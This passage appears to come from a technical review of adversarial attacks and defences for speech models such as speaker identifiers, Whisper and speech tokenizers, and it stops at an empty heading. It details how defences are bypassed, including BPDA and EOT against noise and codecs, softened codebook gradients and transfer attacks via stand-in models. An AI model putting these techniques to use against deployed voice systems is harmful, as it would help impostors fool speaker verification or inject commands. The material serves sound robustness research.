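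The 99.5% could still be relevant to a company that keeps its vocoder secret. However, an attacker might train a similar vocoder and use its gradients as a better stand-in for those of the secret one. Joshi and colleagues did not try this, but it would not be especially difficult, since their vocoder used public code and a public dataset.

Adversarial training looks much worse at ε = 0.01 than at ε = 0.001. The model trained at ε = 0.001 kept 97.2% accuracy on clean recordings and 90.3% under attack. A perturbation of 0.01 is only 14 dB quieter than speech at a level of 0.05. Training at ε = 0.01 reduced clean accuracy by a quarter, and training with PGD above 0.01 did not converge.

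After FGSM training at ε = 0.1, the network was right on only 46.4% of clean recordings, but on 96.1% of those attacked with FGSM at the same ε. FGSM uses the correct answer to compute the perturbation, so the network may have learned to infer the answer from the perturbation. Under PGD at the same ε, its accuracy was only 37.5%.

Joshi and colleagues found that the noise level σ needed to be about ten times the attack strength ε, so σ = 0.01 protected well at ε = 0.001 but not at all at ε = 0.01. Fine-tuning the model on noise without also adding noise at inference gave only 0.5% accuracy at ε = 0.01. For speech recognition, however, Żelasko and colleagues had found that noise was mostly useful in training.

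### Noise followed by the vocoder

Joshi and colleagues concluded that noise followed by the vocoder was the best strategy. Their figures support this only if the vocoder stays secret. When the attacker had exact gradients, the combination did worse than noise alone at every ε in the table and under CW. At ε = 0.01, for example, it kept 86.7% accuracy, compared with 97.7% for noise alone. Its main advantage was against an attacker with approximate gradients at ε = 0.1, where it kept 95.5% accuracy and noise alone kept 18.9%.

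The noise provided most of the protection against exact gradients. At ε = 0.01, adding noise before the vocoder raised accuracy from 0.8% to 86.7%. Adding it before the variational autoencoder raised accuracy from 1.3% to 94.2%. However, when Joshi and colleagues put the noise and vocoder in front of a speaker verification system, performance on clean audio fell severely.

Longer attacks also lowered the combination's accuracy, even with approximate gradients. Accuracy was between 70% and 78% with 50 or 100 rounds, compared with about 95% to 97% in the main comparison. The drop was about as large at ε = 0.001 as at ε = 0.01, which would be surprising if the longer attack were the only cause. The lower accuracy still suggests that the main comparison overstates how well the combination works.

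### Did the attacks flatter the noise?

Chen and colleagues argue that Joshi and colleagues' comparison gave a false sense of security because the attacks did not properly account for the noise's randomness. Joshi and colleagues do not mention averaging over noise draws. They also report the 50- and 100-round attacks separately, so the figures in the main comparison probably come from attacks of only seven rounds.

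The CW result supports the objection. CW doesn't limit the size of the perturbation, so a well-run attack should eventually succeed on every recording, but the identifier with added noise kept 96.9% accuracy. Joshi and colleagues allowed only ten steps for each value of the constant c. They also set the margin κ to zero, which let the attack stop as soon as a wrong name scored as high as the right one. A perturbation that barely works with one noise draw can easily fail with the next.

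Joshi and colleagues combined the scores of three undefended networks. Under PGD at ε = 0.001, the networks had accuracies between 2.2% and 27.7% individually and 66.4% when combined. A stronger attack might have found perturbations that fooled all three.

Hidden gradients don't seem to fully explain the noise results, though. PGD reduced accuracy to 18.9% at ε = 0.1 and 2.0% at ε = 0.2, so the gradients were still useful to the attack. FGSM was much weaker than PGD at those sizes, as expected.

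Cohen and colleagues' certificate, described earlier, gives a way to check the smaller perturbations without running any attack. In a recording of average length, about 3.7 seconds, a change of 0.001 to every sample has an L2 norm of

$$0.001 \times \sqrt{59{,}200} \approx 0.243$$

With σ = 0.2, a vote over many noisy copies is guaranteed to resist this change if the model is right on at least 89% of the copies. The model's average accuracy on single noisy copies was 98.0%, so a vote could probably certify most recordings of this length. Joshi and colleagues used one copy and computed no certificates, but this estimate makes their high accuracy at ε = 0.001 plausible even against a much better attack.

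The same calculation does not support the table's 97.7% at ε = 0.01. The perturbation's norm would be 2.43, or about 12σ, and even 100,000 noisy copies that all agree certify a radius of only 3.8σ. The 97.7% may be roughly right or far too high, and only a stronger attack could show which.

### Twenty-two ways to transform the recording

Chen and colleagues tested noise and other transformations on an older kind of speaker identifier that uses a statistical model instead of a neural network. They used 1,000 recordings from ten speakers and set ε to 0.002. The 22 transformations were four that act directly on the samples, three frequency filters, seven speech codecs and eight versions of a new method called feature compression.

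Feature compression groups similar frames of a recording and replaces each group with its average. With the setting used in the table, 100 frames become 20. The grouping starts from randomly chosen frames, so the result varies each time.

Chen and colleagues first ran attacks that ignored the defence. The table shows percentage accuracy for selected transformations. CW again uses a margin of zero.

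| Transformation | Clean | PGD, 10 rounds | CW |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8 | 0.0 | 6.5 |
| Noise, 16 dB below the speech | 89.2 | 77.8 | 89.1 |
| Rounding | 86.8 | 61.2 | 86.8 |
| Median of neighbouring samples | 83.9 | 21.3 | 77.1 |
| Mean of neighbouring samples | 98.1 | 0.0 | 96.8 |
| Low-pass filter | 96.9 | 0.0 | 84.6 |
| Speex codec | 93.8 | 7.2 | 88.1 |
| MP3, constant bit rate | 96.4 | 0.0 | 87.6 |
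| MP3, variable bit rate | 99.6 | 0.0 | 87.4 |
| Feature compression | 94.0 | 16.3 | 91.4 |

Averaging neighbouring samples kept accuracy at 96.8% under CW, but accuracy fell to zero under PGD. With no margin, CW produces examples that the model only barely gets wrong, so almost any processing can undo the attack. When Chen and colleagues raised the margin to 50, accuracy with averaging fell to zero under CW too. This is another reason to discount the high CW figures in Joshi and colleagues' comparison.

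PGD defeated several transformations even when the attacker didn't know about them, so only a few had much robustness left for an adaptive attack to remove. Noise and rounding did best against the unaware attacker, but both became much less effective once the attacker took them into account. BPDA with g(x) ≈ x was enough against rounding, and EOT was enough against noise and feature compression.

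This doesn't refute the noise result in Joshi and colleagues' comparison, because Chen and colleagues used far less noise. For speech at a level of 0.05, noise 16 dB below it has σ of about 0.008, or four times ε. Joshi and colleagues used σ = 0.2, twenty times the larger ε of 0.01, on a network they had fine-tuned to handle it. By their rule of ten times ε, Chen and colleagues' weaker noise should have failed as a defence. Chen and colleagues are right that the earlier attacks were inadequate, but they didn't run a better attack on the same defence.

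Chen and colleagues' black-box results are more favourable to noise. The FAKEBOB attack estimates a gradient by submitting many slightly altered recordings and comparing their scores. Noise added by the defence also changes the scores, which makes the estimates unreliable. Noise and feature compression therefore remained effective against FAKEBOB even when the attacker queried the complete system. Chen and colleagues suspect that query attacks designed for randomised models would do better.

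### Why some codecs seemed to survive

Opus, Speex, AMR and the constant-bit-rate versions of AAC and MP3 appeared to withstand white-box adaptive attacks. Under FGSM and PGD, BPDA did not lower accuracy with these codecs below the level an attacker could already reach by ignoring the codec. Variable-bit-rate AAC and MP3 were easy to bypass. Under CW, for example, BPDA lowered accuracy with variable-bit-rate AAC by 70 percentage points.

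The explanation is how closely each codec's output matches its input. Chen and colleagues measured the distance between recordings before and after each transformation, and found it was much smaller for rounding and the variable-rate codecs than for the constant-rate ones. They also found the constant-rate output no longer lined up with the original in time, so g(x) ≈ x is a poor assumption for those codecs.

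A codec delay that a listener would barely notice can reverse the gradient an attacker relies on. At 16,000 samples per second, one cycle of a 1,000 Hz tone lasts 16 samples. If the codec delays the sound by eight samples and the attacker assumes no delay, the gradient at that frequency has the wrong sign, and each step changes the audio in the opposite direction to the one intended. Chen and colleagues suggest aligning the recordings from before and after the codec before applying the gradient, or finding a closer approximation of the codec.

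Several results suggest that these codecs withstood BPDA only because its gradient was imprecise. An attacker who knows about Speex can still ignore it when crafting the attack, and doing so reduced accuracy to 7.2%. Speex's true robustness therefore can't be higher than that, even though BPDA failed against it. FAKEBOB, which needs no gradient from the codec, lowered accuracy with constant-rate AAC by 53.3 points when it queried the complete system.

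CW with BPDA also achieved a high success rate against the constant-rate codecs, but it needed larger perturbations. Against constant-rate AAC, the perturbation was about 33 dB below the speech, compared with 53 dB for an attack that ignored the codec. Its amplitude was therefore about ten times larger, but it was still quiet compared with the speech.

### How the ranking changes

Adversarial training has the most trustworthy figures of the three defences, though not the highest. When Chen and colleagues extensively tuned PGD against an adversarially trained identifier, the identifier's accuracy at ε = 0.002 fell only from about 54% to 47%. The vocoder gave almost no protection when the attacker merely switched to exact gradients.

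For speaker identification at ε = 0.001, noise still ranks first, with adversarial training close behind and the vocoder a distant third. At ε = 0.01, noise has by far the highest measured accuracy, but that measurement is also the least certain. Adversarial training's 39.4% is more dependable, but the method lowers clean accuracy more than most users would accept. These results don't carry over directly to speech recognition, which can't tolerate such loud noise.

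It is unclear how well newer denoisers withstand attackers who know the defence, because researchers rarely attack them with exact gradients. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) combines BPDA and EOT instead, since calculating gradients through every diffusion step is too computationally demanding. When estimating gradients, its attack assumes that cleaning leaves the recording unchanged, the same kind of assumption that failed against the vocoder. The paper also leaves one competing denoiser out of the adaptive test because that denoiser needs three diffusion passes per recording.

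A defence isn't robust just because breaking it takes a lot of computation. Athalye and colleagues point out that a defence is no more robust if breaking it takes ten seconds instead of one. Diffusion models add noise to the audio before they clean it, and *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* attributes most of the protection from AudioPure, a diffusion-based defence, to that noise. A convincing test of such a defence would need accurate gradients through the cleaning step and enough noise samples to average out the randomness.

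## Whether protection carries over to unforeseen attacks

Defenders usually have to choose a defence before they see the attack. The attack may use a different method, a larger perturbation or a different source model than they prepared for, and an adaptive attacker will have studied the defence first. In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness for Speaker Verification by Self-Supervised Learning*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2021) consider it impractical to expect a defender to know the attacker's algorithm, and they criticise adversarial training and trained filters for depending on that knowledge.

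### Why some defences depend on their training attack

Adversarial training lowers the loss on the perturbations that the training attack finds within a chosen limit. The objective does not cover perturbations outside that limit, and accuracy can collapse on them, as it did when Joshi and colleagues attacked their speaker identifier at ten times its training ε.

How the limit measures size matters too. Nafez and colleagues give the earlier approximation of the worst-case loss in a general form:

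$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta, y) \approx L(x,y) + \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(x,y)\|_q, \qquad \frac{1}{p}+\frac{1}{q}=1$$

If the limit caps the change to each sample (p = ∞), training penalises the sum of the gradient's absolute values (q = 1). If it caps the L2 norm of the change (p = 2), training penalises the gradient's L2 norm (q = 2).

Suppose the loss gradient for a one-second recording is 0.0001 at each of its 16,000 samples, while another recording has a gradient of 0.1 at 16 samples and zero elsewhere. The absolute values add up to 1.6 in both cases, so training with a cap on the change to each sample penalises them equally. With a cap of ε = 0.001, the loss can rise by at most 0.0016 on either recording. If the attacker instead has an L2 limit of 0.126, which is the norm of a change of 0.001 to every sample, the loss on the first recording can still rise by only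 0.0016. On the second, the attacker can change just the 16 sensitive samples by about 0.03 each and raise the loss by 0.05, or 32 times as much.

A denoiser trained on pairs of attacked and clean recordings has a similar weakness, because it learns to undo the patterns produced by a particular attack on a particular model.

Researchers call noise addition and generative cleaning attack-independent because building these defences doesn't depend on any particular attack. They may still work better against some attacks than others.

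### Cleaners that have and have not seen the attack

*A Study of the Removability of Speaker-Adversarial Perturbations* tested cleaners on speaker verification, varying how much they knew about the attacks. The attacks hid the speaker's identity by pushing the vector for a recording away from its original position. One attack was MI-FGSM, a version of PGD whose steps follow a running total of past gradients. Another was SSED, a neural network trained to produce a perturbation in a single pass.

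The table shows the EER for male speakers, in per cent. Without an attack, it was 1.2%. The attacks did not take any of the cleaners into account.

| Cleaner | MI-FGSM | SSED |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7 | 18.6 |
| Rounding | 18.5 | 3.9 |
| AAC compression | 21.6 | 12.6 |
| Median of neighbouring samples | 38.7 | 18.1 |
| Added noise, 25 dB below the speech | 13.0 | 4.9 |
| Vocoder | 13.7 | 8.7 |
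| Denoiser trained on ordinary noise | 56.6 | 18.1 |
| Same denoiser trained on the attack | 30.7 | 1.3 |

The denoiser trained on ordinary noise was almost useless against the MI-FGSM perturbation. The SNR was 31.2 dB before cleaning and 31.3 dB afterwards, so the denoiser left the perturbation in place. Loudness doesn't explain the failure, because the training noise covered a similar range, 28 to 36 dB below the speech. The denoiser had probably learned to recognise recorded background noise, which the perturbation didn't resemble.

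Training the same denoiser on MI-FGSM examples helped, but less than adding random noise, which requires no knowledge of the attack. The trained denoiser brought the recording closer to the original, with an SNR of 35.1 dB, while added noise moved it further away, to 23.9 dB. A defender who measures only how well a defence restores the sound could therefore choose one that is worse at restoring the speaker's identity.

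Much of the error that remains after vocoder cleaning may come from the vocoder's own distortion rather than the attack. When a different verification network processed the same MI-FGSM recordings, its EER was 18.0% without a cleaner and 13.9% with the vocoder, almost the same as the 13.7% in the table.

SSED perturbations were much easier to learn to remove than MI-FGSM perturbations. The researchers suggest that this is because a network produces SSED perturbations in one pass, whereas MI-FGSM computes a new perturbation step by step for every recording. The denoiser trained on SSED also worked well on unfamiliar speech. It lowered the EER from 17.2% to 1.7% on English recordings from another dataset, and from 34.3% to 3.2% on male Mandarin speakers. Added noise lowered the Mandarin EER only to 26.3%.

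Each trained denoiser was tested only against the attack used to create its training pairs. The results show that knowing the attack may not be enough to defend against it, and that a denoiser can carry over to new speakers and languages. They don't show how a denoiser trained on MI-FGSM would perform against SSED, or the reverse.

The researchers also trained an SSED generator and its remover together, which brought the EER back to 1.2% and the SNR to 50.3 dB. When they trained the remover after the generator was finished, the SNR reached only 36.4 dB. Joint training could suit a privacy tool that hides a voice from strangers and lets chosen recipients restore it, but an impostor has no reason to train an attack jointly with a defender's remover.

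### Self-supervised cleaning

Self-supervised models learn from unlabelled speech, for example by filling in hidden parts. Wu and colleagues used such a model to clean recordings for speaker verification. They blanked out stretches of time or bands of frequencies in the speech features, or added Gaussian noise, and trained the model to rebuild the original features, without using any attacked recordings. To clean a recording, they ran its features through several identical copies of the model in sequence.

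The cleaner was tested against FGSM, five-round BIM and JSMA. JSMA is a useful addition because it changes one feature value at a time, choosing the one that matters most, while FGSM and BIM spread the perturbation over the whole input. In one comparison, nine copies of the network reduced false acceptances under attack from 66% to 26% and false rejections from 79% to 24%. However, the cleaner raised the EER on clean recordings from 5.9% to 10.5%.

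For these figures, Wu and colleagues set the threshold on clean recordings, as an operator unaware of the attack would. This is more realistic than an EER calculated on attacked recordings, which uses a threshold that no operator could have known before the attack. By their measure, about a quarter of the attacked trials still ended in the wrong decision.

The attacks in that comparison targeted the verification system without the cleaner. An earlier paper by the same group, *Adversarial defense for automatic speaker verification by cascaded self-supervised learning models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021), also reports successful defence against attackers who knew about the cleaner. But it covered only BIM and one verification system, so it doesn't show that the cleaner resists informed attackers in general.

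Other self-supervised models can help even if they weren't trained to clean speech. *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification for Speaker Verification* (2023) found that one such model, TERA, gave some protection, though less than the paper's own diffusion model, DAP. DAP was trained on attacked speech and worked against perturbations with either a per-sample limit or an L2 limit.

*Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* later provided a better test of whether training on attacks helps. It compared DAP, trained on L2-limited PGD examples computed against one verification network, with AudioPure, trained only on unattacked audio. The table gives the EER under attacks on the same network, averaged over 10, 50 and 200 rounds. The last column shows how often the query attack FAKEBOB got an impostor accepted. All figures are percentages.

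| Purifier | PGD, L2 limit | PGD, per-sample limit | MI-FGSM | FAKEBOB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7 | 59.7 | 59.1 | 76.6 |
| DAP | 17.7 | 12.9 | 19.3 | 6.4 |
| AudioPure | 3.5 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

AudioPure did better than DAP against every attack, including the one that DAP had trained on. Poor generalisation can't be the main reason for DAP's weakness, since DAP did better against PGD with the limit it hadn't trained on than with the one it had. A more likely reason is that AudioPure adds noise before cleaning and DAP does not.

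The comparison supports the case for attack-independent defences, but the attacks are less varied than their names suggest. The three gradient attacks use gradients from the same network and differ mainly in how they compute each update from the gradient. The change from a per-sample limit to an L2 limit is also modest. The per-sample limit was 30 units on the 16-bit scale, while the L2 limit of 6,400 allows about 18 units per sample when spread evenly over an eight-second recording. Either limit therefore allows quiet perturbations across the whole recording.

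### An attack on meaning

*Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* tested denoisers against a less familiar attack, T-SemAttack. A speech tokenizer turns a recording into the representations that a recogniser or language model works with. T-SemAttack changes the recording so that its internal representations no longer resemble those of the original, as measured by cosine similarity, rather than aiming for a particular wrong transcript. It targets three neural encoders and a set of simple frequency features at once, which is meant to make the damage carry over to other systems.

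The perturbation is about 18 dB below the speech, much louder than most of those discussed so far, and the researchers don't claim it is imperceptible. On English recordings from many speakers, it raised WER to 125.9% on Whisper and 103.9% on VibeVoice, a recogniser the attacker had not used. Standard denoisers left much of this damage in place. After DeepFilterNet3, for example, WER was still 114.0% on Whisper and 37.8% on VibeVoice.

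DeepFilterNet3 did work on ordinary noise, lowering VibeVoice's WER from 3.9% to 1.1% when Gaussian noise was 15 dB below the speech. Noise that the recogniser could already tolerate is much easier to remove than a perturbation aimed at its weak points.

A scaling experiment on another recogniser, HuBERT, helps explain why partial cleaning fails. At full strength, T-SemAttack produced a WER of 192.8%, while Gaussian noise with the same energy produced 9.8%. Halving the amplitude of the perturbation still left a WER of 59.1%, so a denoiser that did the same without damaging the speech would leave most of the transcript wrong.

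Denoisers can also fail against such attacks when the perturbation is quiet. Nafez and colleagues tested CleanUNet, another standard denoiser, against their transferred perturbations, which were at least 27 dB below the speech. CleanUNet lowered the WER of a privately fine-tuned Whisper model on Polish only from 86.7% to 64.2%. A diffusion purifier lowered it to 51.8% but more than doubled the error rate on clean speech.

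The tokenizer researchers also tried to make the tokenizer itself more robust. They scored how well a small language model understood spoken commands from each tokenizer's output.

| Tokenizer | Clean | Gaussian noise | T-SemAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| StableToken, an existing noise-robust design | 96.7 | 95.4 | 35.0 |
| ROSETok, trained on noisy speech | 93.0 | 92.9 | 62.4 |
| ROSETok, then trained on T-SemAttack | 92.7 | 89.3 | 77.9 |

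StableToken shows that a system can be almost unaffected by random noise and still fail under attack. ROSETok combined noise training with a second objective, which kept its representations of noisy speech close to Whisper's representations of the clean original. Together, these protected against the attack much better than StableToken's design did, even though ROSETok had not yet been trained on attacked recordings.

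Another round of training on 2,000 attacked recordings raised the score to 77.9 but made the tokenizer perform somewhat worse with Gaussian noise. That score was measured against the attack that supplied the training examples, so it is weak evidence about unforeseen attacks. The score of 62.4 is more relevant to them.

### Codecs that stop some attacks

Prescott and colleagues found that whether a neural codec protects a recogniser depends on how the attacker computes the gradient, although codecs also look attack-independent because their developers train them to compress sound, not to stop attacks.

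The step in which a codec picks the nearest codebook entry has no useful gradient, so Prescott and colleagues first attacked it with BPDA, which substitutes an approximate gradient, and averaged the gradients over slightly noisy copies of the input. With such a codec in place, Whisper's WER at ε = 0.005 was only about 7%, compared with 76.8% for ordinary PGD on the undefended recogniser. With MP3 compression instead, the WER was 59.2%.

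The 7% WER is suspiciously low. When the attacker ignored the codec and used a perturbation limit of only 0.001, WER was between 8.9% and 11.1% with the same codec settings. An attacker who knows about the codec and can make changes five times as large should do more damage. Prescott and colleagues also found that BPDA had raised the loss only slightly, which suggests that harmful perturbations existed but the attack failed to find them.

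They therefore built an attack that approximates the codebook step itself. It replaces the nearest entry with a weighted mixture of all entries. For a vector r and codebook entries e, the weight of entry j is

$$w_j = \frac{\exp(-\|r-e_j\|^2/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(-\|r-e_k\|^2/\tau)}$$

Suppose two entries are at squared distances of 1 and 2. With τ = 1, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27, so a small change in r shifts the mixture and gives the attacker a usable gradient. With τ = 0.1, the nearer entry gets more than 99.99% of the weight, which is almost what the real codec does. The attack gradually lowers τ from about 1 to 0.1. Prescott and colleagues then test the finished perturbation on the unmodified codec.

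This attack generally produced the highest WER of the three, particularly with few or moderate numbers of codebooks, so a moderate number lost most of the advantage it had shown against ordinary PGD. Even these results may be too favourable to the codecs, because Prescott and colleagues used one schedule for τ instead of tuning it for each codec. They also tested only untargeted attacks with a per-sample limit.

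### What a fair test holds out

A test of generalisation should keep something about the attack out of the defence's training and tuning. Changing only the attack method, the most obvious choice, can make surprisingly little difference. Nafez and colleagues used eight attack algorithms to generate adversarial examples on the public Whisper model, then tested them on a private model trained with TransferBreaker. The attacks included PGD with 1,000 rounds, CW and several designed to transfer well. On Polish, the private model's WER stayed between 22.5% and 26.0% across all eight.

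Changing the model used to compute the perturbation mattered far more. The table compares three ways of fine-tuning the same Whisper model on Polish. "Public-model training" uses only perturbations computed on the original public model. A stand-in is a model that the attacker trains with the defender's procedure. Figures are WER in per cent, and dashes mark combinations without a separate result.

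| Source of the perturbation | Standard adversarial training | Public-model training | TransferBreaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 44.0 | 22.4 | 24.2 |
| Stand-in, trained on other recordings | – | 57.6 | 44.1 |
| Stand-in, trained on the same recordings | – | – | 48.6 |
| Private model itself | 57.0 | 65.8 | 57.5 |

Public-model training was the best defence against perturbations from the public model and the worst against those from the private model. Nafez and colleagues' approximation explains why. For small perturbations, this training minimises the average of

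$$L_t(x,y) + \varepsilon\,\langle \nabla_x L_t(x,y),\, u_b(x)\rangle$$

where L_t is the private model's loss and u_b is the direction that most harms the public model. The second term measures how steeply the private model's loss rises in that one direction. The loss can stay just as steep in every other direction, and an attacker with a closer copy of the private model can find one of them.

Surviving transferred attacks is weak evidence of robustness, because a perturbation made for another model may fail even against an undefended target. Joshi and colleagues' transferred perturbations had no effect on an undefended speaker identifier, so any defence would have passed that test. Testers should first confirm that the transferred attack harms an undefended model, as Nafez and colleagues did, and then repeat the test with perturbations from increasingly close copies of the defended model.

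Tests should also vary the size and norm of the perturbations, with some above the training limit and some concentrated in a few samples instead of spread over the whole recording. An L2 limit doesn't ensure that the changes are concentrated, because the attack may still spread them evenly. Attacks that filter the recording need separate tests, since Alavi's detector trained on additive perturbations did worse against filters than an undefended detector.

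The tester also has to decide how to combine the results of different attacks. If each of five attacks fools a system on a different 10% of recordings, the average success rate is 10%, but an attacker who can try all five succeeds on 50%. In one of their eight tests, Nafez and colleagues combined two attacks by taking the worst result for each recording, which comes closer than an average does to what a persistent attacker could achieve.

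## What each defence costs on clean speech and how the exchange is measured

Most recordings a speech system receives contain no adversarial perturbation, so even a small loss of clean accuracy can cause more errors than the attacks would. All three defences reduce clean accuracy, each for a different reason.

### Where the clean accuracy goes

An adversarially trained model learns to ignore any cue that a perturbation within ε could reverse, including cues that are useful on clean speech. Clean accuracy therefore falls quickly as ε grows. In 2021 speaker identification experiments, Joshi and colleagues measured clean accuracy of 98.8% after PGD training at ε = 0.0001, 97.2% at 0.001 and 70.9% at 0.01.

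A denoiser lowers the speech model's accuracy on clean speech when it removes or distorts detail that the model uses. Fine-tuning the model on denoised recordings can recover most of the loss, as it did with the variational autoencoder.

Added noise masks the quieter parts of the speech. Without fine-tuning on Gaussian noise, the identifier kept 98.0% accuracy at σ = 0.1 but only 87.3% at σ = 0.2. Fine-tuning its last layers on noisy speech raised accuracy at σ = 0.2 to 97.0%, and fine-tuning the whole network raised it to 98.0%. At σ = 0.4, even the fully fine-tuned network reached only 92.5%.

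### Why accuracy and robustness can conflict

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a task in which no model can be both very accurate and robust. Each input has one strong feature, equal to +1 or −1, that matches the correct label 95% of the time, and many weak features that are each only slightly correlated with it.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with a mean of 0.03 for one answer and −0.03 for the other, and a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign gives the right answer 99.9% of the time. If an attacker shifts every feature by 0.06, the strong feature barely changes, but the average of the weak ones moves from 0.03 to −0.03, and its sign is then wrong 99.9% of the time.

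The model has to decide which to trust when the two disagree. On clean inputs, they disagree about 5% of the time, nearly always because the strong feature is wrong. A model with 99% clean accuracy can afford errors on only 1% of inputs, so it can trust the strong feature in at most a fifth of the disagreements. Under attack, the weak features are wrong and the strong one is right on 95% of inputs. The model still trusts it at most a fifth of the time, which limits robust accuracy to 19%. In general, if the strong feature is right with probability p and the model's clean error is at most δ, then

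$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

More training data can't remove this limit, because it comes from the task. A model that uses only the strong feature gets 95% accuracy on both clean and attacked inputs.

Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training on real images could raise clean accuracy when training data were scarce, most clearly on handwritten digits, but lowered it when there were more data.

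Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error under attack into two parts:

$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}$$

Error under attack has two parts, R_nat and R_bdy. R_nat is the share of inputs that the model gets wrong without an attack. R_bdy is the share that it gets right but that lie close enough to a different answer for an attacker to reach it. One example divides the numbers from 0 to 1 into stripes of width ε, whose correct answers alternate between positive and negative. A model that learns the stripes makes no clean errors, but an attacker can always move an input into the next stripe, so its error under attack is 100%. A model that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time with or without an attack.

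Their training method, TRADES, gives the developer direct control over the balance:

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f(x), y\big) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f(x), f(x')\big)\Big]$$

The first term penalises wrong answers on clean inputs, and the second penalises any difference between the model's outputs for x and its perturbed version x'. The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

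| Weight 1/λ | Clean | Under 20-round PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 |
| 0.2 | 89.56 | 37.71 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 |
| 4 | 82.90 | 50.25 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 |

The first increase in the weight lowered clean accuracy by 1.75 points and raised robust accuracy by 11.2 points. The last increase lowered clean accuracy by 1.18 points but raised robust accuracy by only 0.39, so the loss of clean accuracy per point of robust accuracy gained was about 19 times as large as for the first. On the easier task of recognising handwritten digits, the same range of weights lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

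### How much of the loss is the fault of training

The two artificial tasks prove that a conflict is possible, but real data may not resemble them. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how much images of different classes differ. In CIFAR-10, the closest pair differed by 0.212 in at least one pixel value, while attacks usually change each value by at most 0.031. Three other datasets showed similar gaps after they excluded a few duplicated or very noisy images.

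With gaps this large, an accurate and robust classifier must exist. It measures the distance from an input to the nearest possible example of each class and chooses the closest class. If the classes are more than 2ε apart, moving the input by ε can't bring it closer to a wrong class than to the right one. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the stripes touch, so no such classifier exists.

Speech probably passes this test too, since two recordings of different people almost always differ by more than 0.002 at some sample. This doesn't help much in building a speaker identifier, because two recordings of the same person differ just as much. A real classifier has to learn from a few recordings of each person, not from every recording that person could make, as the ideal classifier would require.

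*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that, for any amount of training data, there are tasks where a perfectly robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, but one that is both accurate and robust is impossible to learn. In its example, the sign of one feature always matches the correct label, but the feature is small enough for an attacker to reverse its sign. The other features also determine the label, through a rule too complicated to learn from the available data. Ordinary training can rely on the small feature, so it doesn't have to learn the rule that robust training requires.

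There is also evidence that training methods lose some accuracy unnecessarily. Yang and colleagues found that robustly trained networks did much better on their training images than on new ones. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, narrowed this gap for two methods and improved both clean and robust accuracy.

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, identified the training images that a perturbation of only a tenth of the usual ε could push into the wrong class. Reducing the training perturbations on these images left robustness almost unchanged, and a well-chosen small perturbation improved clean accuracy. Doing the same for the remaining images badly damaged robustness. The usual practice of attacking every training example at full strength therefore gives up some clean accuracy for almost no gain in robustness, at least on images.

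These improvements haven't closed the gap. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 adversarially trained image models with undefended models of the same or a similar design. The trained models' clean accuracy was on average 3.5 to 17.5 points lower, depending on the dataset and the attack. When only identical designs were compared, it was 4 to 14 points lower. Only two adversarially trained models beat their undefended counterparts, by 0.4 points each. Bunzel also complains that papers on robustness rarely report the accuracy of an undefended model, so readers can't see the loss of accuracy. The main speech comparisons do report the undefended model's accuracy, but they have other measurement problems.

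### Curves, averages and worst cases

A curve of accuracy against ε is the most informative measure because it shows the perturbation size at which a defence fails. In Joshi and colleagues' speaker tests, accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.01 was 97.7% with noise of σ = 0.2 and 91.9% with σ = 0.4. At ε = 0.1, it was 18.9% with σ = 0.2 and 44.8% with σ = 0.4. A test at a single ε would have made one noise level look clearly better. They did not test any ε between 0.01 and 0.1, so their curve is missing the most important part, where accuracy with σ = 0.2 collapsed.

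Averages over attacks are much easier to misread. Joshi and colleagues report an average accuracy of 93% for noise followed by a vocoder, compared with 52% for the undefended identifier. PGD at ε = 0.01 reduced the undefended identifier's accuracy to zero, but the 52% average also includes five FGSM results, all above 74%, and a perturbation from an unrelated network that had no effect.

The 93% was also measured against an attacker with only approximate gradients. With exact gradients, the average across the same twelve attack settings is about 76% and the minimum is 3.1%. Noise alone also averages 76%. It did better than the combination against PGD and CW, but the combination made up the difference mainly by doing better against very loud FGSM attacks.

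Taking the worst result avoids this problem but needs a fixed ε. At ε = 0.2, PGD with the best available gradients left every defence in Joshi and colleagues' final comparison below 10%, so a minimum over all values of ε would barely help in choosing between them.

### Two word error rates

Joshi and colleagues' results for 500 rounds of targeted PGD at ε = 0.1 show that, in speech recognition, WER against the true text and WER against the attacker's phrase can give very different impressions. Both defended systems also add a little noise.

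| Recogniser | WER, true text (%) | WER, attacker's phrase (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 100.6 | 16.5 |
| Adversarially fine-tuned | 102.0 | 10.0 |
| With denoiser | 92.4 | 72.0 |

Measured against the true text, all three systems fail about equally. But the attacker got nine-tenths of the chosen phrase from the fine-tuned recogniser, less from the undefended one, and much less from the one with the denoiser. That difference matters a great deal if the phrase is an order to transfer money, but it doesn't help someone who wants a transcript, because the transcript produced with the denoiser was still almost entirely wrong.

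The attacks in this comparison all tried to make the model output a target phrase, and damaged the true text only as a side effect. An attacker who only wanted to spoil the transcript might do more damage with the same ε, so the first column may overstate how well the defences work.

### The loudness an unlimited attack needs

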